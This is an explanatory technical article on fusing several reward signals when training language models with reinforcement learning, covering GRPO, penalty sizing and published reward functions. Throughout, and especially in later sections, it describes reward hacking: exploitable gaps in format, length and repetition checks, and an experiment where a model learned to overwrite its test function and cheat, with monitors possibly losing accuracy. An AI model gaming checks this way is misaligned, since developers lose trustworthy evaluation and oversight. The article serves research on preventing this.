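# Combining several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and how a policy games the combined score

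## What is being combined: policies, scores and the training step

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning late in training, once a model can already predict text and follow instructions. For these models, the action is a written response to a prompt, and the score is a number representing the response's quality.

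That number now rarely comes from a single source. One program may check whether an answer is correct, another may count its words, and a second language model may grade the prose. The training procedure accepts only one number per response, so someone has to decide how to combine the scores, and the combined score can reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

The model being trained is usually called the *policy*. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. A game-playing program passes through many states and can receive a reward at each one, whereas a language model usually gets one prompt, produces one response and receives one reward for it (multi-turn conversations have longer episodes).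 That single reward has to reflect everything the designers care about in the response.

### One step of training

Many current experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same prompt with one another. A step goes like this:

1. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset.
2. The policy generates a group of responses, with enough randomness that they differ.
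3. Each response goes to one or more *scoring services*, which are programs or models that read a response and return a score. Each of these scores is a *channel*.
4. A *fusion rule*, most simply a weighted sum, turns the channels into one number, the reward.
5. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group and works out the response's *advantage*, which is positive for a response above the group's average and negative for one below it.
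6. The program changes the policy's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and responses with a negative one less likely.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on worked examples. Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million scored responses. That is too many for people to grade, so the scoring has to be automatic. A loophole that only one response in ten thousand exploits will still appear hundreds of times.

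### Where the scores come from

The simplest scoring service is a rule check. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes rule-based rewards as the result of verifying an output against specific rules, and notes that much of the literature calls them verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-AI's accuracy check for mathematics requires the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and compares it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler runs the submitted code against test cases. A separate format check tests whether the reasoning appears between two designated tags. These checks take little compute and are consistent, but they measure only what the rule covers.

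Most of what people like about a piece of writing has no such rule. For that, developers train a *reward model*, a model that learns from human preferences to give a response a score. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the training data consists of thousands of such choices. To get from choices to scores, the standard recipe borrows the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and that the probability of $i$ winning a comparison with $j$ is

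$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$, turns this into

$$P(i > j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{with } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $r_i$ is the score that the reward model will output. Equal scores mean even odds. A lead of one point means that the response should win about 73 percent of comparisons, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, with $r_c$ the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ that of the rejected one.

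The formula uses only the difference between scores, as Lambert points out. Adding 100 to every score would not change any prediction. A reward model's score therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 3 means little without the score of another response to the same prompt. This doesn't matter when the reward model is the only reward signal, but it makes the score awkward to add to the result of a rule check that returns 0 or 1.

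The third kind of scoring service is a *judge*, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Under this prompt, the model must compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then choose A, B or a tie. It must not favour an answer because of its length, its position or the assistant's name, which suggests that judges are prone to these biases. A judge needs no training of its own, and a developer can change its criteria by editing the prompt. However, Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models.

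In practice, the boundary between a judge and a reward model is blurry. DeepSeek-AI trained its reward model for helpfulness on verdicts from an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, acting as a judge. It queried the judge four times per pair of responses, shuffling which response came first, then averaged the results and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. The remaining 66,000 pairs are used in place of human preferences and reflect any biases the judge had.

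### Why one score is seldom enough

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the equally weighted sum of two rule-based reward channels, accuracy and format. It left reward models out of the reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies exploit them during large-scale training. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response. The reward did not discourage this because neither channel measured readability.

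For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added a language-consistency channel, the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. It also added a reward model for helpfulness, which reads only the final summary, and one for safety, which reads the entire response. It then summed all the rewards. The language channel made the model slightly worse at its tasks, but DeepSeek-AI kept it because people prefer text they can read. DeepSeek-AI used the preference reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to *reward hacking*, behaviour that earns reward at the expense of what the designers want.

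That was in January 2025, and combining channels has since become common. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models in three settings that together use every kind of source. Rule checks scored accuracy, format and length in mathematics, automatic evaluators scored correctness and citations in answers that must cite documents, and learned reward models scored responses to open-ended requests. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, combined a *primary* channel, which scores the main goal, with an *auxiliary* channel, which scores a side goal. For example, they paired correctness with brevity in mathematics, and passing unit tests with running fast in programming. They explain that developers combine signals because no single signal covers everything they want.

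A response $y$ to a prompt $x$ receives a vector of scores $(R_1(x,y), \ldots, R_K(x,y))$, and the fusion rule $f$ maps this vector to one number, $R_f(x,y)$. Ordinary GRPO computes the update using only $R_f$, not the separate scores.

### From rewards to advantages

For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, GRPO sets the advantage of response $i$ to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

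the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the other three earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a second trained model, the critic, to estimate how much better or worse a response is than expected. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the critic is typically as large as the policy, and GRPO avoids training this extra model by calculating the baseline from the group of responses. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning models, adds that the normalisation emphasises differences among responses to the same prompt, which keeps the training signal usable even when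 rewards are rare.

The drawback is that the advantage does not reflect absolute quality. Rewards of 6, 7, 7 and 8 produce the same advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 3, so training reinforces the best of four poor responses as strongly as the best of four good ones.

The policy learns nothing from a group's rewards if they are all equal. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains that when the reward is a correctness check and every response solves the problem, or none does, each advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient from the reward. Adding a second reward can break the tie. For example, if a group consists of four wrong answers of different lengths, a brevity score separates them, and brevity alone determines which wrong answer the update reinforces.

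The update itself maximises, on average over prompts, the quantity

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Raising $\rho_i$ pays when $A_i$ is positive and lowering it pays when $A_i$ is negative. The clipping removes the gain from moving the ratio beyond a set range, which keeps a single batch from changing the policy too much.

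The last term contains the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from its starting model. In full,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over responses from the trained policy $\pi$, of the logarithm of how much more probable each one has become than it was under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models agree on every response. It grows as the policy shifts towards text that the reference model would seldom have produced, whether that text is better or worse. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much the distance costs, and Lambert describes much of the research on such training as a question of how best to spend a "KL budget".

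Some methods subtract the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO puts it directly in the training objective, as *Part I* notes, so the fusion rule does not act on it and the group normalisation does not rescale it. How strongly the penalty constrains the policy varies widely. DeepSeek-AI set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so for most of the run the term penalised drift from a recent checkpoint but not total drift from the original model.

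### Proxy reward, true reward and hackable pairs

The number that training optimises is the *proxy reward*. The quality that the designers want is the *true reward*, and usually nobody can write it down. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the gap between them precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

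$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, and unhackable if no such pair exists.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose reward is the sum of the values of the rooms it cleans. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy counts each as 1. The proxy is crude but safe, since it never reverses a true ranking. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1), although their true values are 2.5 and 3. Every room the proxy rewards is worth cleaning, but its equal weights are now far enough from the true values to reverse a ranking.

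Skalse and colleagues also proved that if the set includes every policy that acts with some randomness, the only unhackable pairs are trivial ones, where the two rewards rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this standard is too restrictive to be useful. It argues that a good definition must specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. The objection seems right. Skalse and colleagues' definition concerns whether a reversal exists anywhere, and they concede that it is conservative. Nearly every reward in practical use is hackable by that standard, fused or not, so we still need to measure whether training actually reaches the bad policy.

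*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player scores by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Circling earned a higher score than finishing the course, even though finishing was the intended goal.

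DeepMind (2020) interprets the episode as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps to make a goal easier to learn. The reward for targets was of this kind, and it changed which policy was best. According to OpenAI, the game did not directly reward progress around the course, so the main goal had no reward signal of its own. Language-model training with a correctness check does reward its main goal directly.

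### Four stories and a word limit

In an invented example small enough to work through by hand, the prompt asks for a story of at most 300 words. The policy generates four responses. A creative writing judge scores each one out of 10, and a rule-based check counts its words.

| Response | Creative judge's score | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | over the limit |
| B | 7 | within the limit |
| C | 5 | within the limit |
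| D | 8 | over the limit |

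## Domain rules and penalty terms

The judge's scores for the four stories have a mean of 7.25. Stories A and D, which both exceed the word limit, score above the mean, and the two compliant stories score below it. If the reward used only these scores, a training step would make overlong stories more likely and would discourage story B, the better of the two compliant stories. To prevent this, the developer has to include the word count in the reward as a number.

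A developer can add a bonus when a response follows the rule, subtract a *penalty term* when it breaks the rule, or use a *gate*, a condition the response must meet before it can earn credit on other channels. With a bonus of 1 for compliance, stories A to D score 9, 8, 6 and 8. With a deduction of 1 for a violation, they score 8, 7, 5 and 7. Each story scores one point higher with the bonus than with the deduction, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so both versions produce the same advantages. Story A ranks first in both, even though it is over the limit. A gate that gives zero to any story over the limit produces scores of 0, 7, 5 and 0, so only B and C are above the mean.

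### Turning a rule into a number

A format check looks for fixed markers in the text, and developers weight it very differently. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in particular languages, gives format a weight of 0.1 against 1.0 for accuracy. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) awards one point for format and one for accuracy, so a wrong answer in the right format earns half the maximum. *FEVO* (2025), on financial reasoning, gives a malformed response −2.0 without checking correctness, a well-formed wrong answer −1.5, and a well-formed correct answer 2.0.

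Language checks can be graded, like DeepSeek-AI's, or all-or-nothing, like the one in *FEVO*, which deducts a flat 0.5 if neither Chinese nor English reaches a set share of the response. When DeepSeek-AI tested its check on a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's language stayed consistent over training with the check but became steadily less consistent without it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the check left mathematics scores about level and slightly lowered performance on the coding benchmark.

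Repetition is harder to define, because ordinary prose repeats itself too. The usual method counts n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In one experiment, *HAPO* (2025), a method for shortening a model's reasoning, subtracted the share of tokens inside repeated 3-grams from the reward, at full weight. Responses became shorter, but accuracy fell by about a further 5, 8 and 9 percent on three mathematics benchmarks. The paper suggests that the penalty was too strong and proposes longer n-grams and a smaller weight. This explanation seems likely, since a sound derivation repeats many three-token strings.

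*ReasonXL* looks for more specific faults: loops of one to five tokens, single tokens that make up over 15 percent of the text, and runs of four or more identical characters. It caps the total penalty at 1 and gives it a weight of 0.3. *Time-R1* (2025), on reasoning about time, calculates a length penalty and several repetition penalties but subtracts only the largest. This avoids penalizing the same fault twice, since a looping response is usually also long, but it also means that a response's smaller faults add nothing to its penalty.

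### Three published reward functions

The simplest of the three comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. A correct mathematical answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1. To this the developers add a penalty for a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le 16{,}384\\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096}, & 16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1, & |y|>20{,}480.\end{cases}$$

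A correct answer of 18,432 tokens is halfway up the length penalty's ramp, so it earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Generation stops at 20,480 tokens, and the ramp penalizes long answers before they reach that limit.

Mistral's reward function, in *Magistral* (2025), begins with a gate. The response must open with a thinking tag and contain exactly one pair of such tags. It must also put a mathematical answer in a box, or code in a marked block. A response that fails any of these conditions gets 0, and grading stops. One that passes gets 0.1 and can then earn three further amounts:

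- 0.9 if the answer is correct, which for code means passing all the tests in a random selection of 20;
- a length penalty with the same shape as ByteDance's, but falling only to −0.1;
- 0.1 if a language classifier assigns the problem, the reasoning and the answer to the same language.

Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes the most elaborate of the three, which it used to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus on mathematics. The total is

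$$R_{\text{final}}=\tfrac{8}{13}\,R_{\text{acc}}+\tfrac{1}{13}\,R_{\text{rep}}.$$

Here the accuracy score depends on the length $L$ as well as on correctness:

$$R_{\text{acc}}=\begin{cases}\phantom{-}0.5+0.25\,(1+\cos\pi\rho_+), & \text{correct}\\ -0.5-0.25\,(1+\cos\pi\rho_-), & \text{wrong.}\end{cases}$$

For correct answers, $\rho_+$ stays at 0 up to 25,600 tokens, then rises to 1 at the 31,744-token limit, so the score falls from 1.0 to 0.5. For wrong answers, $\rho_-$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first 3,702 tokens, so the score improves from −1.0 to −0.5 as the answer gets longer. Two format rules override these scores. A response without an end marker gets −0.5, and one with a faulty thinking block gets −1.0, even if its answer is correct.

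The repetition term $R_{\text{rep}}$ is minus the larger of two quantities: the share of 5-grams that occur more than five times, and the count of the most frequent such 5-gram divided by a fifth of the number of words. A text that loops a single five-word phrase scores about −1 on this term, which lowers its combined score by 1/13, or about 0.08.

The table gives the totals for responses that do not repeat themselves and that stay in one language.

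| Response | *DAPO* | *Magistral* | *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well under the length limit | 1 | 1.1 | 0.62 |
| Correct, exactly at the limit | 0 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| Wrong, well under the limit | −1 | 0.2 | −0.62 to −0.31 |
| Wrong, exactly at the limit | −2 | 0.1 | −0.31 |
| Faulty thinking tags | no rule | 0 | −0.62 |

In every column, a correct answer of the worst permitted length scores higher than a wrong answer of the best length. The functions differ in how they treat wrong answers, which may be most of the responses early in training. ByteDance's function scores a long wrong answer much lower than a short one, Mistral's scores it slightly lower, and Microsoft's scores it higher.

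Mistral discards groups whose rewards are all equal, which it describes as the groups where every answer is right or every answer is wrong. But its formula keeps any group in which two rewards differ. Taken literally, that includes a group of wrong answers whose rewards differ only because one response mixes languages.

### Content rules with fitted weights

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), by Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a method for rules that no simple program can check, such as a rule against judgemental refusals. The method breaks a safety policy into *propositions*, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, for example that it uses judgemental language or contains disallowed content. Rules then rank responses by which propositions hold. In a simplified example for a request that the model should refuse outright, a short apology with a statement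 of inability scores highest, at 7. Each undesirable quality subtracts one point, and any disallowed content reduces the score to the minimum of 1.

These rankings are not yet a reward. OpenAI already had a reward model trained only for helpfulness, and a deduction of one point may be large or trivial on that model's scale. So Mu and colleagues fitted the weights of the propositions, using the rankings as the target, and added the result to the helpfulness score. In a linear version, with $\phi_j$ equal to 1 when proposition $j$ holds and 0 otherwise, the total is

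$$R_{\text{total}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

If the rules rank response $a$ above response $b$, the total agrees with them only when

$$\sum_j w_j\big(\phi_j(a)-\phi_j(b)\big) > R_{\text{help}}(b)-R_{\text{help}}(a).$$

The right-hand side is how much higher the reward model scores the response that the rules reject. If it scores a harmful answer three points above a polite refusal, the weights must give the refusal an advantage of more than three points. Mu and colleagues alternate between fitting the weights and evaluating the combined reward, and they change the fitting set-up if the results are poor.

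### How large a penalty has to be

The same reasoning gives a minimum size for a single penalty. Let $S(y)$ be a response's score on all the other channels and $p$ the deduction for breaking the rule. The highest-scoring response obeys the rule if

$$p > \max_{y \text{ breaks the rule}} S(y)\;-\;\max_{y \text{ keeps the rule}} S(y).$$

The penalty must be larger than the most a policy can gain by breaking the rule. For the four stories, that gain is 9 − 7 = 2, so any penalty above 2 puts story B first.

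GRPO reinforces every response that scores above the mean, so a violating story can still be reinforced when a compliant one ranks first. With a penalty of 2.5, the stories score 6.5, 7, 5 and 5.5, and the mean is 6. Story A breaks the rule but still has a positive advantage because it scores 6.5. The penalty must exceed 3.5 to push Story A below the mean, and it must exceed 4 to rank every violating story below every compliant one.

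A very large penalty nearly erases the distinctions among compliant responses. With a penalty of 100, the standard deviation of the group's rewards rises to about 49. Stories B and C then get advantages of 1.02 and 0.98, although the judge scored them 7 and 5. The update trains the policy to respect the limit but gives it almost no signal about which story is better.

When the main reward is a correctness check, breaking a rule increases a policy's expected reward if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than $p/g$, where $p$ is the penalty and $g$ is how much more a correct answer earns than a wrong one. For Mistral's language reward, this threshold is 0.1/0.9, or about 11 percentage points, so a policy whose accuracy rises by more than that when it mixes languages earns more by mixing them. For ByteDance's full length penalty, the threshold is 1/2, or 50 percentage points. *Rewards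 for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applied ByteDance's penalty to a task with rewards of 0 or 1 instead of −1 or +1. It halved the penalty because the gap between success and failure had halved, and the full penalty would have carried twice as much weight.

A correctness check has a known range, so a developer can do this calculation before training. A reward model's scores have no fixed maximum, and their spread varies by prompt, so a fixed penalty may be too small for one prompt and far too large for another. Some methods therefore learn the penalty weight during training.

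### A penalty computed for each group

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates a new penalty for every group of responses. The method is for creative writing, where a prompt often combines matters of taste with hard constraints such as a word limit or a required opening sentence. A reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs scores the writing. A separate language model lists the prompt's constraints and passes only responses that meet all of them.

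Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ responses in a group fail the check, and let $r^{\text{vio}}_{\max}$ be the highest writing score among those $k$. Subtracting $\delta$ from each of the $k$ lowers the mean of the group to

$$\bar r' = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i r_i - k\delta\Big).$$

Liao and colleagues want even the best violating response to finish at least a margin $\gamma$ below this new mean, so that $r^{\text{vio}}_{\max}-\delta \le \bar r'-\gamma$. Solving for $\delta$ gives

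$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{n\,r^{\text{vio}}_{\max}+n\gamma-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}.$$

For the four stories, $n$ is 4, $k$ is 2, the best violating score is 9 and the scores sum to 29. With a margin of 1,

$$\delta \ge \frac{36+4-29}{2}=5.5.$$

Story A falls from 9 to 3.5 and story D from 8 to 2.5. The mean falls to 4.5, so story A ends exactly one point below it. Stories B and C keep their scores of 7 and 5, and their advantages are 1.47 and 0.29, which still reflect the difference in quality between them. If every response in a group breaks a constraint, the denominator is zero and no penalty can work, because there is no compliant response to prefer. The method discards such groups.

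The guarantee covers only violations. The penalties lowered the mean, so Story C, the weakest of the four, went from well below it to slightly above it. The update will therefore make a dull story of the right length somewhat more likely.

Liao and colleagues compared the method with three others on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The first used only the writing score and the second only the constraint check. The third, linear weighting, rescaled both to 0–1 and averaged them. WritingBench and WriteEval measure the quality of writing, while ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions.

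| Training reward | IFEval | ComplexBench | WriteEval (win rate) | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.36% | 74.78% | 3.93% | 6.14 |
| Writing score only | 80.41% | 68.42% | 7.95% | 7.05 |
| Constraint check only | 82.77% | 83.94% | 1.24% | 5.73 |
| Linear weighting | 84.04% | 73.91% | 6.40% | 7.13 |
| Per-group penalty, without filtering of groups | 87.14% | 77.83% | 9.31% | 7.34 |
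| Per-group penalty, full method | 86.65% | 79.04% | 11.56% | 7.93 |

The WritingBench score for training on the writing score alone is 7.05 in the paper's results table but 6.35 in its text. It is unclear which is correct, and this report uses 7.05.

Training on either reward signal alone hurt performance on what that signal did not measure. Training on the writing score alone produced the highest reward-model scores of any method during training, but responses grew past 1,400 tokens on average and IFEval accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. Training on the constraint check alone produced the best ComplexBench result by a wide margin, but also the worst writing.

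The full method beats linear weighting in every column, but only part of that lead comes from the penalty, because the method also filters out groups that offer little to learn from. Without the filtering, the lead on WritingBench shrinks from 0.80 to 0.21, while the lead on IFEval stays at about three points, so the penalty seems mainly to improve compliance. The advantage is also less uniform than the paper claims. On the smallest Llama-based model, linear weighting scored higher on ComplexBench, with 53.91 percent against 52.35. In human comparisons on 200 prompts, the full method beat linear weighting 33.5 percent of the time and tied or lost the rest.

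### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A penalty changes which responses are best, and that is its purpose. Reward shaping, by contrast, is meant to leave the goal alone, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 which additions do so. Choose any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

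$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, the rate at which future rewards lose value. Every policy that was optimal before the addition remains optimal, and no new policy becomes optimal. The theorem has a converse as well. For any addition that does not have this form, some environment exists in which it changes the best policy.

The reason is that the added terms cancel. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), an agent that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$ collects

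$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0),$$

which depends only on where it started and where it finished. An agent that travels in a circle gains nothing. The boat in CoastRunners could circle its lagoon for profit because its target rewards did not have this form: each hit paid out, and nothing took the payment back when the boat returned to the same place.

For a language model, the starting state $s_0$ is the prompt, and each new token leads to a new state. The potential is zero by convention once the response is finished, so the added reward totals $-\Phi(s_0)$. This total is the same for every response to the prompt, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean. An ordinary penalty does not cancel because it depends on the finished response, as when a story loses points for exceeding a length limit. The theorem therefore does not cover format, length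 or repetition penalties, and a developer who adds one has to work out how it will affect the ranking of responses.

### How policies get round a penalty

If a length penalty applies only above a threshold, a policy that gains from longer responses has reason to write right up to that threshold. *FLOORA* (2026), a paper on architectural design, adopted ByteDance's length penalty and notes that it gives no incentive to write less. A response of 16,000 tokens receives the same penalty as one of 1,000. This may be better than rewarding brevity itself, which can destroy correctness, but it doesn't discourage padding below the threshold.

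The wrong-answer rule for Phi-4-reasoning-plus has the opposite slope. The score for a wrong answer improves with length up to 3,702 tokens, because Microsoft wanted the model to think for longer when its answer was wrong. The rule only counts tokens, so filler earns the same score as reasoning. During training, wrong answers grew in length faster than correct ones, which the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* attributes to the reward design. The report treats the growth as mostly welcome, since longer responses went with better results on AIME, where the model gained more than ten percentage points in 90 steps. It also reports that AIME scores were only weakly correlated with the reward, and suggests discarding responses far above the median length because they are usually wrong. It is therefore unclear whether the extra tokens in wrong answers were useful work.

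Other checks are easy to pass without doing what they were meant to enforce. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, to stop the model from answering with almost no reasoning, but 100 characters of filler would also pass. Microsoft's repetition rule counts only 5-grams that occur more than five times, so a model could print the same paragraph five times without penalty. Mistral's language check removes code and mathematical notation before classifying the text, so comments inside code go unchecked. Nobody has reported a policy exploiting these last two gaps, but both follow from the published definitions.

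The extreme case is a reward made entirely of such checks. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) rewards length up to 50 words, the share of words that are unique, and the presence of punctuation, and deducts 0.3 from answers under five words. An answer of fifty different words and a full stop earns the maximum on every term, even if the medicine is wrong. The paper acknowledges that its reward contains no notion of medical correctness and relies on earlier supervised training for accuracy. Nothing in the reward would stop reinforcement learning from eroding that accuracy. One response is to add new penalties during training as the policy finds gaps like these.

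### Penalising a response or leaving it out

A developer who detects a bad response can lower its reward or drop it from the update. The second option is called screening, filtering or masking. A penalty teaches the policy to avoid the response, while screening only stops the policy from learning from it.

In *DAPO*, ByteDance dropped truncated responses from training and later added a penalty that increases gradually with length. Plain GRPO scored 30 percent on AIME 2024, and dropping truncated responses raised the score to 36. *DAPO* explains that a flat penalty for truncation punishes sound reasoning that merely reached the length limit. Another change brought the score to 38, and the gradual length penalty then raised it to 41. ByteDance added the techniques one after another, so these gains might differ in another order.

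Later results on how to treat truncated responses depend on the setting. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained in stages with a rising length limit. Dropping truncated responses helped in the first stage, at about 8,000 tokens, but penalising them was better in the last, at about 32,000. A plausible reason is that a tight limit cuts off many responses that were heading towards a correct answer, while those that exceed a generous limit have more often gone wrong. *VL Norm* (2025) found neither approach effective for a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, an arithmetic puzzle. Dropping truncated responses led to the longest responses, probably because exceeding the limit was not penalised, and the penalty led to the shortest, which limited exploration. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) used a firm penalty, scoring overlong responses −1 and wrong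 ones 0. About a tenth of its model's responses were abnormally long because of excessive repetition, so they contained little sound reasoning that a penalty might discourage.

Length can be measured exactly, but cheating is harder to detect. An experiment on programming problems compared the two options for dealing with cheating. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open-weight model, on 992 LeetCode problems and left a loophole in the grading that let a submitted program overwrite the function that ran its tests. With no countermeasure, the model learned to exploit the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it cheated on about 79 percent of evaluation responses, up from almost none before training.

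The researchers then added monitors to flag cheating, and either penalised the flagged responses or screened them out. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced cheating to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 percent. Both resulting models also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers. Under screening, however, attempts to overwrite the tests increased. Screening removed the successful cheats but did not penalise related behaviour in the remaining responses.

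Imperfect monitors widened the gap between screening and penalties. Across all levels of accuracy, cheating exceeded 20 percent in four screening runs and one penalty run. One monitor, a language-model judge, caught 85 to 95 percent of the cheating but was only about 50 percent accurate overall, because it also flagged many honest solutions. Penalties based on its verdicts still gave some protection, while two of the three screening runs ended in cheating. However, at equal monitor accuracy, screened models scored 2.3 percentage points higher than penalized models on the programming task, probably because penalizing an honest solution discourages good code, while screening only discards it.

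The one penalty run that failed shows how detection changes the size calculation. A correct program earned 3.0 and proper formatting 0.5. A detected cheat lost 3.0 and kept 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer. The monitor in that run was 90 percent accurate, so one cheat in ten went through and earned the full 3.5. On average, cheating earned

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 3.5=0.8,$$

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and training reinforced it. If a monitor catches a fraction $q$ of violations and a violation gains $g$, the penalty must satisfy $qp>g$, or $p>g/q$. Here that means a penalty above 3.33. The researchers suggested 4.0, while warning that a larger penalty also does more damage to honest programs that the monitor flags by mistake.

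That calculation treats $q$ as fixed, but training can lower it. In the runs that ended in cheating, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, which used the judge and screening, responses grew sharply to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge's accuracy on the longest responses was far below 50 percent. The researchers thought there were too few runs to establish that the policy had learned to evade the monitor. Higher monitor accuracy also did not always mean less cheating. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was only 80 percent accurate during training, yet penalties based on it kept cheating at zero. With penalties from a simulated monitor that was 90 percent accurate, cheating averaged 15 percent. The simulated monitor made errors at random, so a few cheats always escaped, whereas the probe may have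 detected signs that come before a cheat.

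## Scores from judges of creative writing

The penalty calculations for the four stories used the creative judge's scores of 9, 7, 5 and 8 without checking their accuracy. Unlike a word count, which can be measured directly from the text, a creativity score is an estimate of what readers would think of the story. Training can improve the stories only as far as these estimates are accurate, and they have to stay accurate as the policy changes its writing to get higher scores.

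### Learning from readers' votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, used readers' votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer each other's prompts with short stories and readers upvote the ones they like. Raw vote counts are poor labels, because an early story collects votes for longer and a lead of two or three votes may be luck. So the researchers kept only stories with at least ten upvotes and paired two stories only if their counts differed by at least 25 percent. The winner also had to have been posted later, so that longer exposure could not explain its lead. The longer story won 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing.

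The filtering mattered more than the number of pairs. A small reward model levelled off at 65 percent agreement with readers when trained on a much larger set of stories paired without regard to posting time. Another model, trained without the length correction, reached 70 percent, but mostly by picking the longer story.

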